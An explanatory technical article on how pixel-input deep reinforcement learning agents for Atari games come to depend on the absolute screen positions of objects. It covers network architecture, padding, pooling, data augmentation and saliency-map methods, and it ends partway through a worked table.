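# Location-dependent features in deep reinforcement learning agents that play from pixels

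## Pixel-input agents and what it means to depend on location

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward from an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward, along with the next observation. A pixel-input agent observes only the screen image, usually as a stack of a few recent frames. Since 2013 researchers have trained such agents on old video games, sometimes to scores above those of expert human players, and then tried to work out what the trained networks respond to. An agent may have learned to use the relative positions of objects, for example by moving the paddle left when the ball is to its left. It may instead have learned which action to take when certain pixels light up at certain places on the screen. If the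 game's layout never changes, both kinds of agent can earn the same score.

### Learning from reward

The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a when the observation is s. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it. The image goes in, raw action scores called logits come out, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward over time, with later reward counting for less:

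R = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards from the next step onwards, and the discount factor, γ, is a number just below 1. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) used γ = 0.99, which makes a reward a hundred steps away count for about 37 per cent of one that arrives now. Many agents also output a value estimate, V(s), the network's prediction of R from the present state if the agent keeps following its policy.

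Researchers have used several methods to train agents on these games. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to predict the discounted reward that will follow each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random moves. The network has no separate policy output. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) trains an actor, which outputs the policy, and a critic, which outputs the value estimate, on several copies of the game at once. A2C is the same method with the copies running in step. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is another actor-critic method that discourages any single update from changing the policy too much. IMPALA runs many actors that play with slightly outdated copies of the policy, and a central learner corrects for the delay.

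### The Atari test bed

Much of the evidence comes from games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. The Arcade Learning Environment (Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling, 2013) runs the original games in an emulator and lets a program control the joystick. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the first DQN agents, trained on seven of the games. The agents beat all earlier learning methods on six games and a human expert on three. The network received only the screen, the changes in score, a signal at the end of the game and the list of legal actions, with no access to the emulator's internals.

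A raw frame is 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, and the console draws sixty of them a second. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to grey, shrank it to 110 by 84 and cropped it to an 84-by-84 square that roughly covers the playing area. They stacked the last four frames because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The agent therefore receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 grey values per decision. *TOYBOX* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) notes that the console's entire working memory is 1,024 bits. Those bits include the game state, which is the positions, speeds and score from which the console draws the screen. A pixel-input agent never receives the game state and has to recover whatever it needs from the picture.

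Set-ups vary a little. Greydanus and colleagues fed their network one 80-by-80 frame at a time and replaced the frame stack with a recurrent layer, which carries memory from step to step. The environment usually repeats each action the agent chooses, commonly for four or five frames. At four frames per action, the agent makes fifteen decisions a second.

The games are also nearly deterministic. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, point out that each game in the original test bed starts in the same state, and that in almost all games the same sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome. An agent can therefore score well without using the screen. They demonstrated this with the Brute, an algorithm that records the histories it has played and replays the best one so far, with an occasional random action to look for improvements.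 On Space Invaders, the Brute averaged 1,432 points and DQN averaged 673. They then turned on "sticky actions", which make the emulator ignore the agent's new choice with probability 0.25 and repeat the previous action. The Brute's score fell to 148, while DQN scored 687.

*Dopamine* (2018), a research framework for training such agents, turns sticky actions on by default, but practice has never been uniform. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains the test bed, documents versions of the game Amidar with a repeat probability of 0.25 and versions with none. Sticky actions are a limited test of location dependence because they change the timing of play but not the layout of the screen. In Breakout, the brick wall, the side walls and the score are in the same places in every game. DQN's steady result is good evidence that the agent reacts to the screen, but it could still be reacting to pixels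 at fixed positions.

Four of the games recur throughout the literature on this question.

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. The ball removes each brick it hits. The player has five lives, according to the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page. Foley and colleagues write that a full game consists of clearing the same wall twice, for 432 points each time. A player who cuts a gap through the wall, known as a tunnel, can send the ball up through it to bounce along the top and remove many bricks without another hit from the paddle.

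Pong is table tennis seen from above. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left, and each tries to get the ball past the other.

In Space Invaders, the player moves a gun left and right at the bottom of the screen, shelters behind shields, and shoots at rows of aliens that descend and shoot back. Amidar is a maze game in which the player runs along a lattice of tracks and scores points by colouring in each stretch it covers, while enemies patrol the same lattice and kill the player on contact.

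### Invariance and equivariance

Two definitions make "depends on location" precise. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, state them for any function f, any input x and a transformation L of the input. The function is invariant to L if transforming the input leaves the output alone:

f(L[x]) = f(x)

It is equivariant if the output changes in a corresponding way, which a second transformation K describes:

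f(L[x]) = K[f(x)]

A function that counts the bricks on the screen is invariant to shifting the image sideways, as long as no brick moves off the edge. A function that returns the ball's horizontal coordinate is equivariant, because moving the ball ten pixels to the right increases its output by ten.

Now take an idealised Breakout in which the left half of the screen is a perfect mirror of the right. Let L flip all four stacked frames from left to right, which reverses the ball's direction of travel as well as its position, and let K swap the actions "left" and "right" and leave the others as they are. The flip is a symmetry of the game if it changes neither the rewards nor the odds of what happens next, that is, if the mirrored action in the mirrored state earns the same reward and leads to the mirrored next state. An agent that respects the symmetry then satisfies

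π(mirrored a | mirrored s) = π(a | s)

and V(mirrored s) = V(s). If it moves left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.2 in some position, it should move right with probability 0.7 and left with probability 0.2 in the mirror image. The policy is equivariant and the value estimate is invariant. Pong has the same structure turned on its side: flip the screen top to bottom and "up" swaps with "down".

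In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) class reflection across a line of symmetry as a change that alters the game state but keeps the meaning of the scene, which makes it useful as a test. Real Breakout is not quite symmetric, however, and van der Pol and colleagues had to remove two small decorative blocks from the bottom corners of the screen to make the mirror image exact. A good policy also need not mirror its action probabilities when the scene is mirrored. Suppose the ball is dropping dead centre on to a centred paddle, so that the scene is its own mirror image. A symmetric policy would give left and right equal probabilities, but a policy that always nudges the paddle slightly left may do just as well, because both nudges are worth the same. A failed mirror test can therefore indicate either a harmless habit or a fault, and the score is needed to tell which.

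An ordinary convolutional network, the usual type for images, does not enforce the mirror equation. Its filters slide across the picture, so shifting an object shifts the network's internal response, but a flipped object is a different pattern that the network has to learn separately. Van der Pol and colleagues built flip symmetry into networks and found that these networks learned Pong faster than ordinary ones. The gain was much smaller on Breakout, where they built the symmetry into only the early layers. They suggest that the unconstrained final layers may have undone some of the benefit. This is plausible, because a policy can break the symmetry even when the network's early features respect it.

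The policy should be invariant to sideways shifts of the scene, though not to flips. If the ball and the paddle both move twenty pixels to the right, the direction from paddle to ball stays the same, and so does the correct action. This holds only when the side walls and the bricks don't affect the ball's path. A ball heading right from mid-screen may come down without touching anything, but the same ball started near the right-hand wall bounces back, so the paddle has to be somewhere else to meet it.

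### Three ways to depend on location

Breakout therefore requires some dependence on location. The agent must move the paddle to where the ball will land, which it cannot do if its network has discarded the ball's position. "The network's response changes when the ball moves" is true of every competent Breakout agent, so it helps to distinguish three things this statement can mean.

A location-dependent feature is a network's internal response to an object that changes with the object's position on the screen, even when the relations that matter to the task stay the same. For example, a unit may respond strongly when the ball is on the left and weakly when it is on the right, whatever the paddle is doing. Convolutional networks can carry such information through to their output. Its presence is harmless in itself, because it doesn't determine how later layers use it.

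A network can also have relational features, which respond to an object's position relative to other objects, such as the distance from ball to paddle. These may well be built from location-dependent features, since one way to compute a distance is to subtract one position from another.

Location dependence is a problem when a network responds correctly to an object only at its usual location. The network has then learned a positional shortcut, a rule that works in training because objects always appear in their usual places but fails when they are moved.

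A toy game with a single decision shows the difference between the last two. A ball will land at horizontal position b, and the paddle starts at p. The agent can move the paddle 20 units left or right, or leave it where it is, and it catches the ball if the paddle ends up at b. In training, p is always 40, and b is 20, 40 or 60.

The difference policy moves right if b − p is positive, moves left if it is negative, and stays still if it is zero. The lookup policy ignores the paddle and uses a table that maps b = 20 to left, b = 40 to stay, and b = 60 to right. After training, someone shifts the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, 20 units to the right.

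| Scene | Ball b | Paddle p | b − p | Difference policy | Lookup policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 | 40 | −20 | left, catches | left, catches |
| Training | 40 | 40 | 0 | stays, catches | stays, catches |
| Training | 60 | 40 | 20 | right, catches | right, catches |
| Shifted | 40 | 60 | −20 | left, catches | stays, misses |
| Shifted | 60 | 60 | 0 | stays, catches | right, misses |
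| Shifted | 80 | 60 | 20 | right, catches | no entry |

The difference policy still works because the shift cancels: (b + 20) − (p + 20) = b − p. The lookup policy uses only b, so the shift does not cancel. On the training scenes, p is always 40, so b − p equals b − 40 and the two policies are the same function. They earn the same reward, and further training on those scenes would not favour either one. Which one a network learns depends on its architecture and on chance during training.

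The last row is less clear-cut because a neural network always outputs something, even for a position where a lookup table could have no entry. If the network treats 80 like the nearest position it was trained on, it goes right and catches the ball by luck. An agent that relies on a shortcut can therefore keep part of its score after a shift, which is a reason to test many positions rather than one.

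A translation intervention moves one or more objects on the screen and leaves the rest unchanged. It can expose a shortcut only if it breaks the regularity that the shortcut relies on, which here is the paddle's fixed starting position. Moving only the ball from 40 to 60 in the second training scene reproduces the third training scene, so both policies go right and catch the ball. Moving only the paddle from 40 to 60 instead makes the lookup policy miss. Reflecting the training scenes about the line x = 40 would not expose the shortcut, because the lookup policy swaps left and right correctly.

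Breaking the regularity makes the new scene off-distribution, meaning unlike the observations the agent saw in training. A network can fail on an unfamiliar image for reasons unrelated to any rule about position, so a failure after a shift is reason to suspect a shortcut, but confirming one requires further criteria.

In the real Breakout, the agent moves the paddle all over the bottom of the screen, so a policy as crude as the lookup table would miss balls during training. A shortcut can stay hidden there only if it relies on a regularity that ordinary play never breaks. The clearest example is the side walls, which never move. The ball's distance from the left wall and its absolute horizontal position on the screen therefore differ only by a constant, and we cannot tell from scores in the unmodified game which of the two an agent uses.

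## How the network stores absolute position

An agent can exploit a fixed wall or a fixed starting place only if its network preserves absolute position from the pixels to the action scores. The structure of the usual networks preserves it. Most pixel-input agents use one of two convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The older is the Nature-CNN, named after the journal in which Mnih and colleagues published an enlarged DQN in 2015. The newer and deeper one is the Impala-CNN, introduced with the IMPALA method. In both, convolutional layers turn the screen into a small grid of features, and fully connected layers turn the grid into action scores or values.

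### From 84 by 84 pixels to 512 numbers

A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input and records, at each stop, the weighted sum of the values under the filter. Each filter produces one feature map, or channel. If the input is n pixels wide, the filter k pixels wide and the stride (the distance between stops) s pixels, and nothing surrounds the image, the output has this width:

(n − k) / s + 1

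The first layer of the Nature-CNN has 8-by-8 filters and a stride of 4, so each filter is applied at (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions in each direction across an 84-by-84-pixel frame. The same calculation, with each layer's own filter size and stride, gives the output sizes of the later layers.

| Layer | Filter | Stride | Output | Weights (without biases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: four frames | – | – | 84 × 84 × 4 | – |
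| Convolution 1 | 8 × 8 | 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8,192 |
| Convolution 2 | 4 × 4 | 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 32,768 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36,864 |
| Flattening | – | – | 3,136 | 0 |
| Fully connected | – | – | 512 | 1,605,632 |

Flattening writes the 7 × 7 × 64 values out as one long list. The fully connected layer after it holds about 95 per cent of the network's weights. The corresponding layer in the basic Impala-CNN holds 83.76 per cent of that network's 626,256 parameters (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, *Impoola*, 2025).

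The convolutions and the fully connected layer treat place in opposite ways. A filter in the third convolution has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights and applies the same 576 at all 49 stops. Unit k of the fully connected layer computes

h_k = max(0, b_k + Σ W_k[i, j, c] · F[i, j, c])

where F[i, j, c] is the value of channel c at row i and column j of the grid, b_k is a constant, and the sum runs over all rows, columns and channels. The weights carry the indices i and j, so each of the 49 cells has 64 × 512 = 32,768 weights of its own, and nothing ties the weights of one cell to those of its neighbour. When the ball moves one cell to the right, the same feature value meets a different set of weights.

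Weights that depend on location can be combined into a relational feature. In an idealised network with columns numbered 0 to 6, one channel has the value 1 in the ball's cell and 0 elsewhere, and another does the same for the paddle. A unit whose weights in column j are j on the ball channel and −j on the paddle channel computes how far the ball is to the right of the paddle. With the ball in column 5 and the paddle in column 3, it gives 5 − 3 = 2, and if both move one column to the right, it still gives 6 − 4 = 2. The max in the formula cuts off negative distances, so a second unit with the signs reversed has to cover the cases where the ball is to the left of the paddle.

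Another unit might have a weight of 1 on the ball channel in column 5 and 0 everywhere else. It responds to a ball in column 5 wherever the paddle is, and later layers could use its output as a positional shortcut. Both units fit into the same layer, and the architecture does not favor the first.

### What a small shift does

Each cell of the final grid summarises a 36 × 36 pixel patch of the screen. The strides multiply to 4 × 2 × 1 = 8, so neighbouring patches start eight pixels apart. If the whole scene moves by exactly eight pixels, the values in the grid shift by one cell, except at the edges. A move of one, two or three pixels does not correspond to a shift by whole cells.

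Along a single row of pixels, the first layer's eight-pixel-wide windows start at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on. A bright dot at pixel 10 lies in the windows that start at 4 and 8, where the filter multiplies it by weights 6 and 2 respectively (counting from 0). If the dot moves to pixel 11, the filter multiplies it by weights 7 and 3 instead, so the filter's outputs change, possibly a lot. The dot lines up with weights 6 and 2 again only when it reaches pixel 14, one window further on. The second layer's windows start at every other position of the first layer's 20-by-20 output map, so even a four-pixel shift changes the second layer's output, and the full pattern recurs only after eight pixels. An object can therefore have 64 different alignments with the network's sampling grid, from eight horizontal and eight vertical offsets.

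The console's picture is 160 pixels wide and the network's is 84, so one console pixel is about half a network pixel. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) moved the shields in Space Invaders by one and three console pixels. These moves are roughly 0.5 and 1.6 pixels at the network's input, well short of a full stride.

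The agent may choose the same action even when the features change. In Breakout, the ball passes through many alignments during play, so the later layers can learn to handle them. Bricks disappear from the wall, but the remaining bricks always have the same alignment, so training never requires the network to recognise the wall when it is shifted half a stride sideways.

Image classifiers have the same weakness, even after training on objects in many positions. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, shifted small photographs by random amounts of up to eight pixels and checked how often a classifier kept its answer. ResNet-18, a standard network, kept its answer 70.1 per cent of the time on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in a hundred categories.

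The patches also overlap, because they are 36 pixels wide and spaced only eight pixels apart. A pixel near the middle of the screen can lie in 25 of the 49 patches, while a corner pixel lies in one. A small object therefore appears in several cells at once. Pham and Cangelosi explain in *Pay Attention to What and Where?* that, as a result, a map computed on the feature grid and stretched back over the screen can be displaced from the objects it should mark. They note that windows without overlap would preserve location exactly but make learning less efficient.

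### Position from the edges of the image

The difference between 25 patches and one provides information about position before the fully connected layer. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) analyzes this effect for a filter of odd width w that moves one pixel at a time over an unpadded image. As it moves, the filter applies all w weights to a pixel well inside the image, but only one to the outermost pixel, two to the next, and so on up to w. A filter can therefore respond to an object near the right edge and miss an identical object near the left edge, because the weight that would detect it never reaches that far.

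Their experiment used a classifier, but it is close to the question about game agents. They drew a red and a green block on a black 32-by-32 image, and the network had to say whether red was to the left of green. The task is purely relational, but in the 2,000 training images every red-left pair was near the top and every green-left pair near the bottom, so height alone also gave the answer. They then swapped the heights in a second test set. The network had four convolutional layers and then took each channel's maximum over the whole image, which supposedly discards position.

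| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, usual heights | Accuracy, swapped heights |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zeros around the image, size preserved | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Image wrapped round at the edges | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider ring of zeros, every weight reaches every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With no padding, the network got almost every answer wrong after the swap, so it had learned height, which was easier, and ignored the order of the colours. When the border treatment removed the clue to height, the network learned the order of the colours instead. It was less accurate overall, but the swap did not lower its accuracy.

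Zero padding, the most common way to handle image edges, surrounds the image with zeros so that the output is as large as the input. The zeros change the output near the edges, and later layers can spread this difference inwards. For example, in a row of seven pixels that all equal 1, with a zero added at each end, a filter that adds up three neighbours gives 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2. A second pass with the same padding gives 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5. The first, second and third positions now have different values, even though the input was the same everywhere. Each further layer carries the difference at least one position deeper.

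*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) measured how much absolute position information ordinary image classifiers contain. Islam, Jia and Bruce froze the weights of trained classifiers and trained a single small convolution on top to output the same image for every photograph, one that brightens steadily from left to right. The rank correlation between the output and the target was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 for the small convolution applied directly to pixels. Deeper layers gave higher correlations than shallow ones, with 0.10 from VGG16's first block and 0.66 from its fifth.

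Removing the zero padding from VGG16 lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. Some of that drop may have come from altering a network trained with padding, but adding padding to the small convolution on its own raised its score from 0.01 to 0.27, which suggests that the padding itself contributes to the correlation.

*Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a larger study by the same group, reaches the stronger conclusion that a lack of padding "precludes position encoding". This seems to contradict the 0.2 per cent in the table, where the unpadded network relied on position more than any other, but the two probably measure different things. On a blank image, an unpadded network produces the same value in every cell, so a convolution on top of it cannot recover position. When an object is near the border, the network's response to it depends on how many filter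 weights can reach it.

These border effects are probably a minor source of position in the Nature-CNN, which has no padding. Kayhan and van Gemert placed a picture in one of two opposite corners of a larger black image, then widened the black border until a network could no longer classify the corner correctly. ResNet-18 succeeded with the picture 128 pixels from the edge, but BagNet-33, whose units each cover a patch 33 pixels wide, failed far from the border. The Nature-CNN's patches are only slightly larger, at 36 pixels. Its fully connected layer can provide position without the border because it has separate weights for every cell. The Impala-CNN has such a layer too, but its convolutions also pad the image. Its final units each cover more than the whole frame, so the border can influence every cell even before the flattening.

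### Why training leaves the dependence in place

A fully connected layer could in principle learn to treat all 49 cells alike. Ordinary training gives it little reason to. After each batch of play, the weight from channel c at cell (i, j) to unit k changes in proportion to

δ_k · F[i, j, c]

where δ_k is the error signal that reaches unit k. If the channel is silent at that cell in every training frame, F[i, j, c] is always 0 and the weight stays at its random starting value.

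In Breakout the paddle stays at the bottom of the screen and never enters the top three rows of the grid, which cover pixels 0 to 51. If a channel responded only to the paddle, its 3 × 7 × 512 = 10,752 weights for those rows would never be updated. Actual channels respond to several things, so fewer weights stay wholly untrained, but no training example ever adjusts them for a paddle at the top. Some training schemes use weight decay, which shrinks unused weights towards zero, but *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar and Castro, 2025) lists a weight decay of zero for Rainbow, an improved DQN. If an experimenter drew a paddle at the top of the screen, its features would pass through more or less arbitrary weights into all 512 units. The agent might then fail even though it had learned no rule about where paddles belong.

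This kind of network can do very badly at positions left out of training. In a supervised experiment reported in *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) gave networks a 64-by-64 image with a single white pixel and asked for its coordinates. A network with convolutional and fully connected layers and 85,000 parameters was off by less than half a pixel on average when the test positions were scattered among the training positions. When they trained it on three quarters of the image and tested it on the remaining corner, it failed completely, because it had not learned a rule for coordinates that extended to that corner.

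Their remedy, CoordConv, adds two channels to a layer's input for each cell's row and column numbers, both scaled from −1 to 1. If the network learns zero weights for these channels, the layer is an ordinary convolution. A CoordConv network with 900 parameters solved the coordinate task for scattered positions and for the missing corner.

Liu and colleagues also put CoordConv layers into Atari agents. With A2C, the agents scored significantly higher on some games and never significantly worse. With Ape-X, a DQN variant that collects experience from many copies of the game, the researchers noticed no immediate difference. The mixed result fits the layer arithmetic, because position helps in these games but the flattened layer already supplies much of it. The experiment tested agents only on the layouts they had trained on, where extra access to absolute position doesn't hurt performance. *Do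 Geometry-Aware Positional Encodings Help Transformers in Spatial Imperfect-Information Games?* (2026) found that it can hurt in a different setting, a board wargame played by transformers, which need explicit position labels. Labels that combined absolute and relative position worked well on maps of the training size but poorly when the size changed.

Atari games rarely show an agent objects in unfamiliar places. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how many variables a policy needs to track. Pong requires about five: the ball's two coordinates, its two velocities and the height of the agent's paddle. Breakout requires the ball, the paddle's horizontal position and the pattern of remaining bricks. The paddle's height in Breakout, its horizontal position in Pong and the walls are left out because they never change, so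 a network can treat them as constants without losing information.

Random starts and sticky actions, two standard sources of randomness, do little to reduce the network's dependence on absolute position. With random starts, the environment performs a random number of idle steps, commonly up to thirty, before the agent takes over. This changes where the enemies are when play begins. In Breakout, idle steps don't change the picture, because the ball isn't launched until the player presses "fire". Sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the agent's last action unexpectedly, have more effect. They move the paddle off its intended path, so the agent meets combinations of ball and paddle positions that it would otherwise have avoided, and more of the flattened layer's weights receive useful updates. But the layout stays fixed, and the paddle still moves along the same line.

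Delfosse and colleagues trained their agents with sticky actions, but every agent still scored lower, on average, when the researchers altered the games in ways that people coped with. Many of those alterations changed colours or rules without moving anything, so the drops in score don't measure location dependence. They do show that an agent can tolerate random timing and still be fragile to other changes.

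### Replacing flattening with average pooling

If the flattened layer is the main store of absolute position, removing it should make agents less sensitive to where things are. Global average pooling does this by replacing each channel's grid with its mean:

g_c = (1 / HW) · Σ F[i, j, c]

H and W are the height and width of the grid. In the Nature-CNN, averaging would replace 3,136 numbers with 64, and the next layer would need 32,768 weights instead of 1.6 million. Moving a feature from one cell to another leaves the average unchanged.

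Trumpp and colleagues added this pooling step to the Impala-CNN and named the result Impoola-CNN. They tested it mainly with PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels are generated by a program, so agents can be tested on levels they didn't train on. At twice the basic width, pooling reduced the network's parameters from 1,441,680 to 409,488. The largest pooled network they tried scored 17 per cent higher on new levels than the largest flattened one, with 35 per cent fewer parameters. In the easy setting, with 200 training levels, the flattened network scored almost as well as the pooled one on the training levels but worse on new ones. In the hard setting, with 1,000 training levels, it scored worse on both.

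They also measured location dependence directly in Bigfish, a game where the player's fish eats smaller fish. They shifted all the fish together by up to eight pixels over a fixed background, preserving the distances between them, and added up the absolute changes in the action probabilities. For example, if the probabilities of three actions change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.6. The score ranges from 0 (no change) to 2. The shift changed the flattened network's probabilities substantially and the pooled network's much less. The agent was more sensitive to the shift with averaging down to a 2-by-2 grid, which preserves coarse position, than with full pooling.

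The differences between games also fit this explanation. In some Procgen games the camera follows the player, so the player always appears at the same point on the screen. An object's place on the screen then equals its position relative to the player, so a location-dependent feature is also a relational feature. Pooling therefore discards useful information in these games. The flattened network did better in two of them, CoinRun and Ninja, especially early in training, but not in a third, Caveflyer. In the hard setting the early advantage faded and the pooled network finished ahead. Pooling helped most in games where the camera does not follow the player.

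Sokar and Castro tested pooling on Atari with the Rainbow agent, over 200 million steps and five runs per game, and explain the benefit differently. Widening the fully connected layer usually makes agents worse, but with pooling the wider networks improved substantially, both on their main set of 20 games and on the full set of 60. The original Nature-CNN improved too. They credit a small and well-structured connection between the convolutions and the rest of the network, and two of their other results support this explanation. Removing 90 per cent of the weights from the flattened layer alone also helped, even though the remaining weights still belonged to particular cells. Deepening the convolutional part greatly raised performance with the flattening still in place.

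Their Atari tests used the same layouts for training and testing, so these gains can't come from better handling of moved objects. At most, reduced location dependence could have made learning faster, since a pooled network can apply what it learns about a ball in one cell to a ball in another. The size of the layer doesn't fully explain the gains either, because Sokar and Castro found that taking each channel's average scored higher than taking its maximum, though both produce the same number of outputs. Gradual pruning also brought no improvement when Trumpp and colleagues tried it on Procgen, though they suspect that the method suits value-based agents such as DQN better than PPO.

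The gain on new Procgen levels is therefore the best candidate for a benefit of weaker location dependence, but only a partial one, because pooling also changed the number of weights and the training dynamics. The direct measurement covers one game and compares action probabilities on prepared images, so it doesn't show how many points an agent would lose if someone moved the fish during play.

Pooling does not fully remove position either. In 2021, Islam and colleagues trained a network ending in global average pooling to identify which cell of a 7-by-7 grid held a small photograph, and it was right every time. Different channels encoded different places, so the averages still contained the photograph's position. When the researchers randomly shuffled the channels after pooling, accuracy dropped to 21.4 per cent. An agent can encode position in the same way, with a channel that responds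 only when the ball is on the left, and it may have to do so in Breakout because playing the game requires the ball's position.

Averaging also weakens the signal from small objects. A ball that occupies one cell of a 7-by-7 grid contributes only 1/49 of its value to the channel's mean, and the rest comes from the background. *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026) describes a small model that plays a first-person shooter and divides the screen into roughly 1,024 pieces. Its designers rejected plain averaging because empty space diluted the signal from enemies and walls. They used a weighted average instead, in which the model learns how much weight to give each piece.

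Pooling can also remove information about the distance between objects. The Nature-CNN's remaining layers can still detect that a ball and a paddle are both present, but they can recover the distance between them only if both lay within the 36-pixel patch covered by a single earlier unit, or if the channels encode their positions separately. Removing location-dependent weights can therefore damage the relational features that an agent builds from them.

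### Shifting the training images

Random-shift augmentation shifts the input images and leaves the network unchanged. DrQ, which Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus introduced in 2020, pads each 84-by-84 frame with four pixels on every side, copied from the edge, and cuts out a random 84-by-84 window. This moves the scene by up to four pixels in each direction. The agent trains on several shifted copies of the same moment and averages their value estimates. RAD (reinforcement learning with augmented data), also from 2020, feeds altered images to an otherwise unchanged learning method. One alteration is a random crop from 100 by 100 pixels to 84 by 84.

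Both methods sped up learning on simulated robot-control tasks, and Trumpp and colleagues list data augmentation among the techniques that have helped agents generalise on Procgen. But faster learning on an unchanged task is weak evidence that a network relies less on position. Training on several versions of each image also makes a network less likely to memorise individual frames, which would help even if it relied on position just as much as before.

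Islam and colleagues measured the effect on position more directly, though in classifiers. They trained on two different crops of each picture and penalised any difference between the crops' pooled features. On CIFAR-100, consistency, the share of answers that stayed the same after a shift of up to eight pixels, rose from 70.1 to 85.6 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 72.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, an easier set, consistency rose from 90.8 to 94.8 per cent, but accuracy fell from 93.1 to 92.1 per cent. On the much larger ImageNet set, consistency rose by less than one percentage point.

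For an Atari agent, shifts from −4 to +4 pixels cover all eight alignments with the Nature-CNN's combined stride, so the agent sees the brick wall in positions that ordinary play never produces. Small displacements of the whole picture should therefore do less harm. But four pixels is only half a cell of the final grid, so the paddle still never appears in the upper rows, and the weights there remain as untrained as before. Cropping from 100 pixels to 84 moves the scene over a range of 16 pixels, or two cells, and can push objects near the border out of the picture.

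Another limit of whole-frame shifts is that, whatever their size, they move the ball, paddle, bricks and walls together, so the objects keep their usual positions relative to each other. An agent that times its moves by the ball's distance from a brick that has always been there can perform just as well under such training, but it could still fail if someone moves only that brick.

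## Saliency maps and what they reveal about position

The network's structure allows an agent to act on absolute position, but only experiments can show whether a trained agent does so. Researchers usually begin with a saliency map, a heat map laid over the game frame that shows how strongly each part of the screen affects the network's output. A ball lights up, for example, if changing its pixels would change the agent's action scores. Work on Atari agents has mostly used four kinds of saliency map, based on gradients, local blurring, masked objects, and attention built into the network.

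### Gradients

A gradient map records how fast an output changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2017), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set it out for DQN agents, with Q(s, a) as the predicted discounted reward for action a in frame s. Q is a complicated function of the frame, but close to one particular frame s₀ a linear function approximates it:

Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

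Here w holds one number per pixel. If a pixel's number is 0.3, raising that pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the predicted reward by about 0.003. The map shows the size of these numbers. For an actor-critic agent, the same calculation uses the logits or the value estimate. The derivatives of several outputs form a matrix called the Jacobian, so researchers often call the method Jacobian saliency. It takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives the derivatives of an output with respect to every pixel.

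The maps are often hard to read. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the gradient can point towards changes with no physical meaning, which produce frames the game would never draw. Gradients are also a poor guide to movement because a derivative describes only tiny changes in brightness. When a ball moves by its own width, some pixels switch from white to black and others from black to white.

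### Blurring one spot at a time

Greydanus and colleagues therefore removed detail from one small region at a time. Their method works as follows for a point (i, j) in the current frame I.

1. Blur the whole frame with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 3 pixels. Call the result A.
2. Make a mask M, a round Gaussian bump centred on (i, j) with a variance of 25, so its standard deviation is 5 pixels.
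3. Blend the two images pixel by pixel: I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M.
4. Run the network on I and on I′, leaving all earlier frames unchanged, and compare the logits: S_π(i, j) = ½ ‖logits(I) − logits(I′)‖².
5. Compare the value estimates in the same way: S_V(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))².
6. Repeat at every fifth pixel in each direction, then enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the screen.

If a white pixel has brightness 1 in the frame and 0.1 in the blurred copy, and the mask peaks at 1, the pixel's brightness drops to 0.1 at the centre of the mask. Five pixels away, where the mask's value is about 0.61, it drops to 0.45, and ten pixels away it drops only to 0.88. Because the effect fades gradually, the blur smears a ball without adding the hard edges of a grey square. On an 80-by-80 frame, sampling every fifth pixel in each direction requires 16 × 16 = 256 blurred frames instead of 6,400.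 Greydanus and colleagues coloured the policy scores blue and the value scores red. They used logits because probabilities gave less sharp maps.

The table works through the policy score for an invented agent with three actions.

| Blurred spot | Logits: stay, left, right | S_π | Probability of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0, 2.0, 0.5 | – | 63% |
| Ball | 1.0, 0.5, 1.5 | 1.625 | 19% |
| Paddle | 1.0, 3.5, −0.5 | 1.625 | 91% |
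| A brick | 1.2, 1.9, 0.5 | 0.025 | 57% |
| Score display | 2.0, 3.0, 1.5 | 1.5 | 63% |

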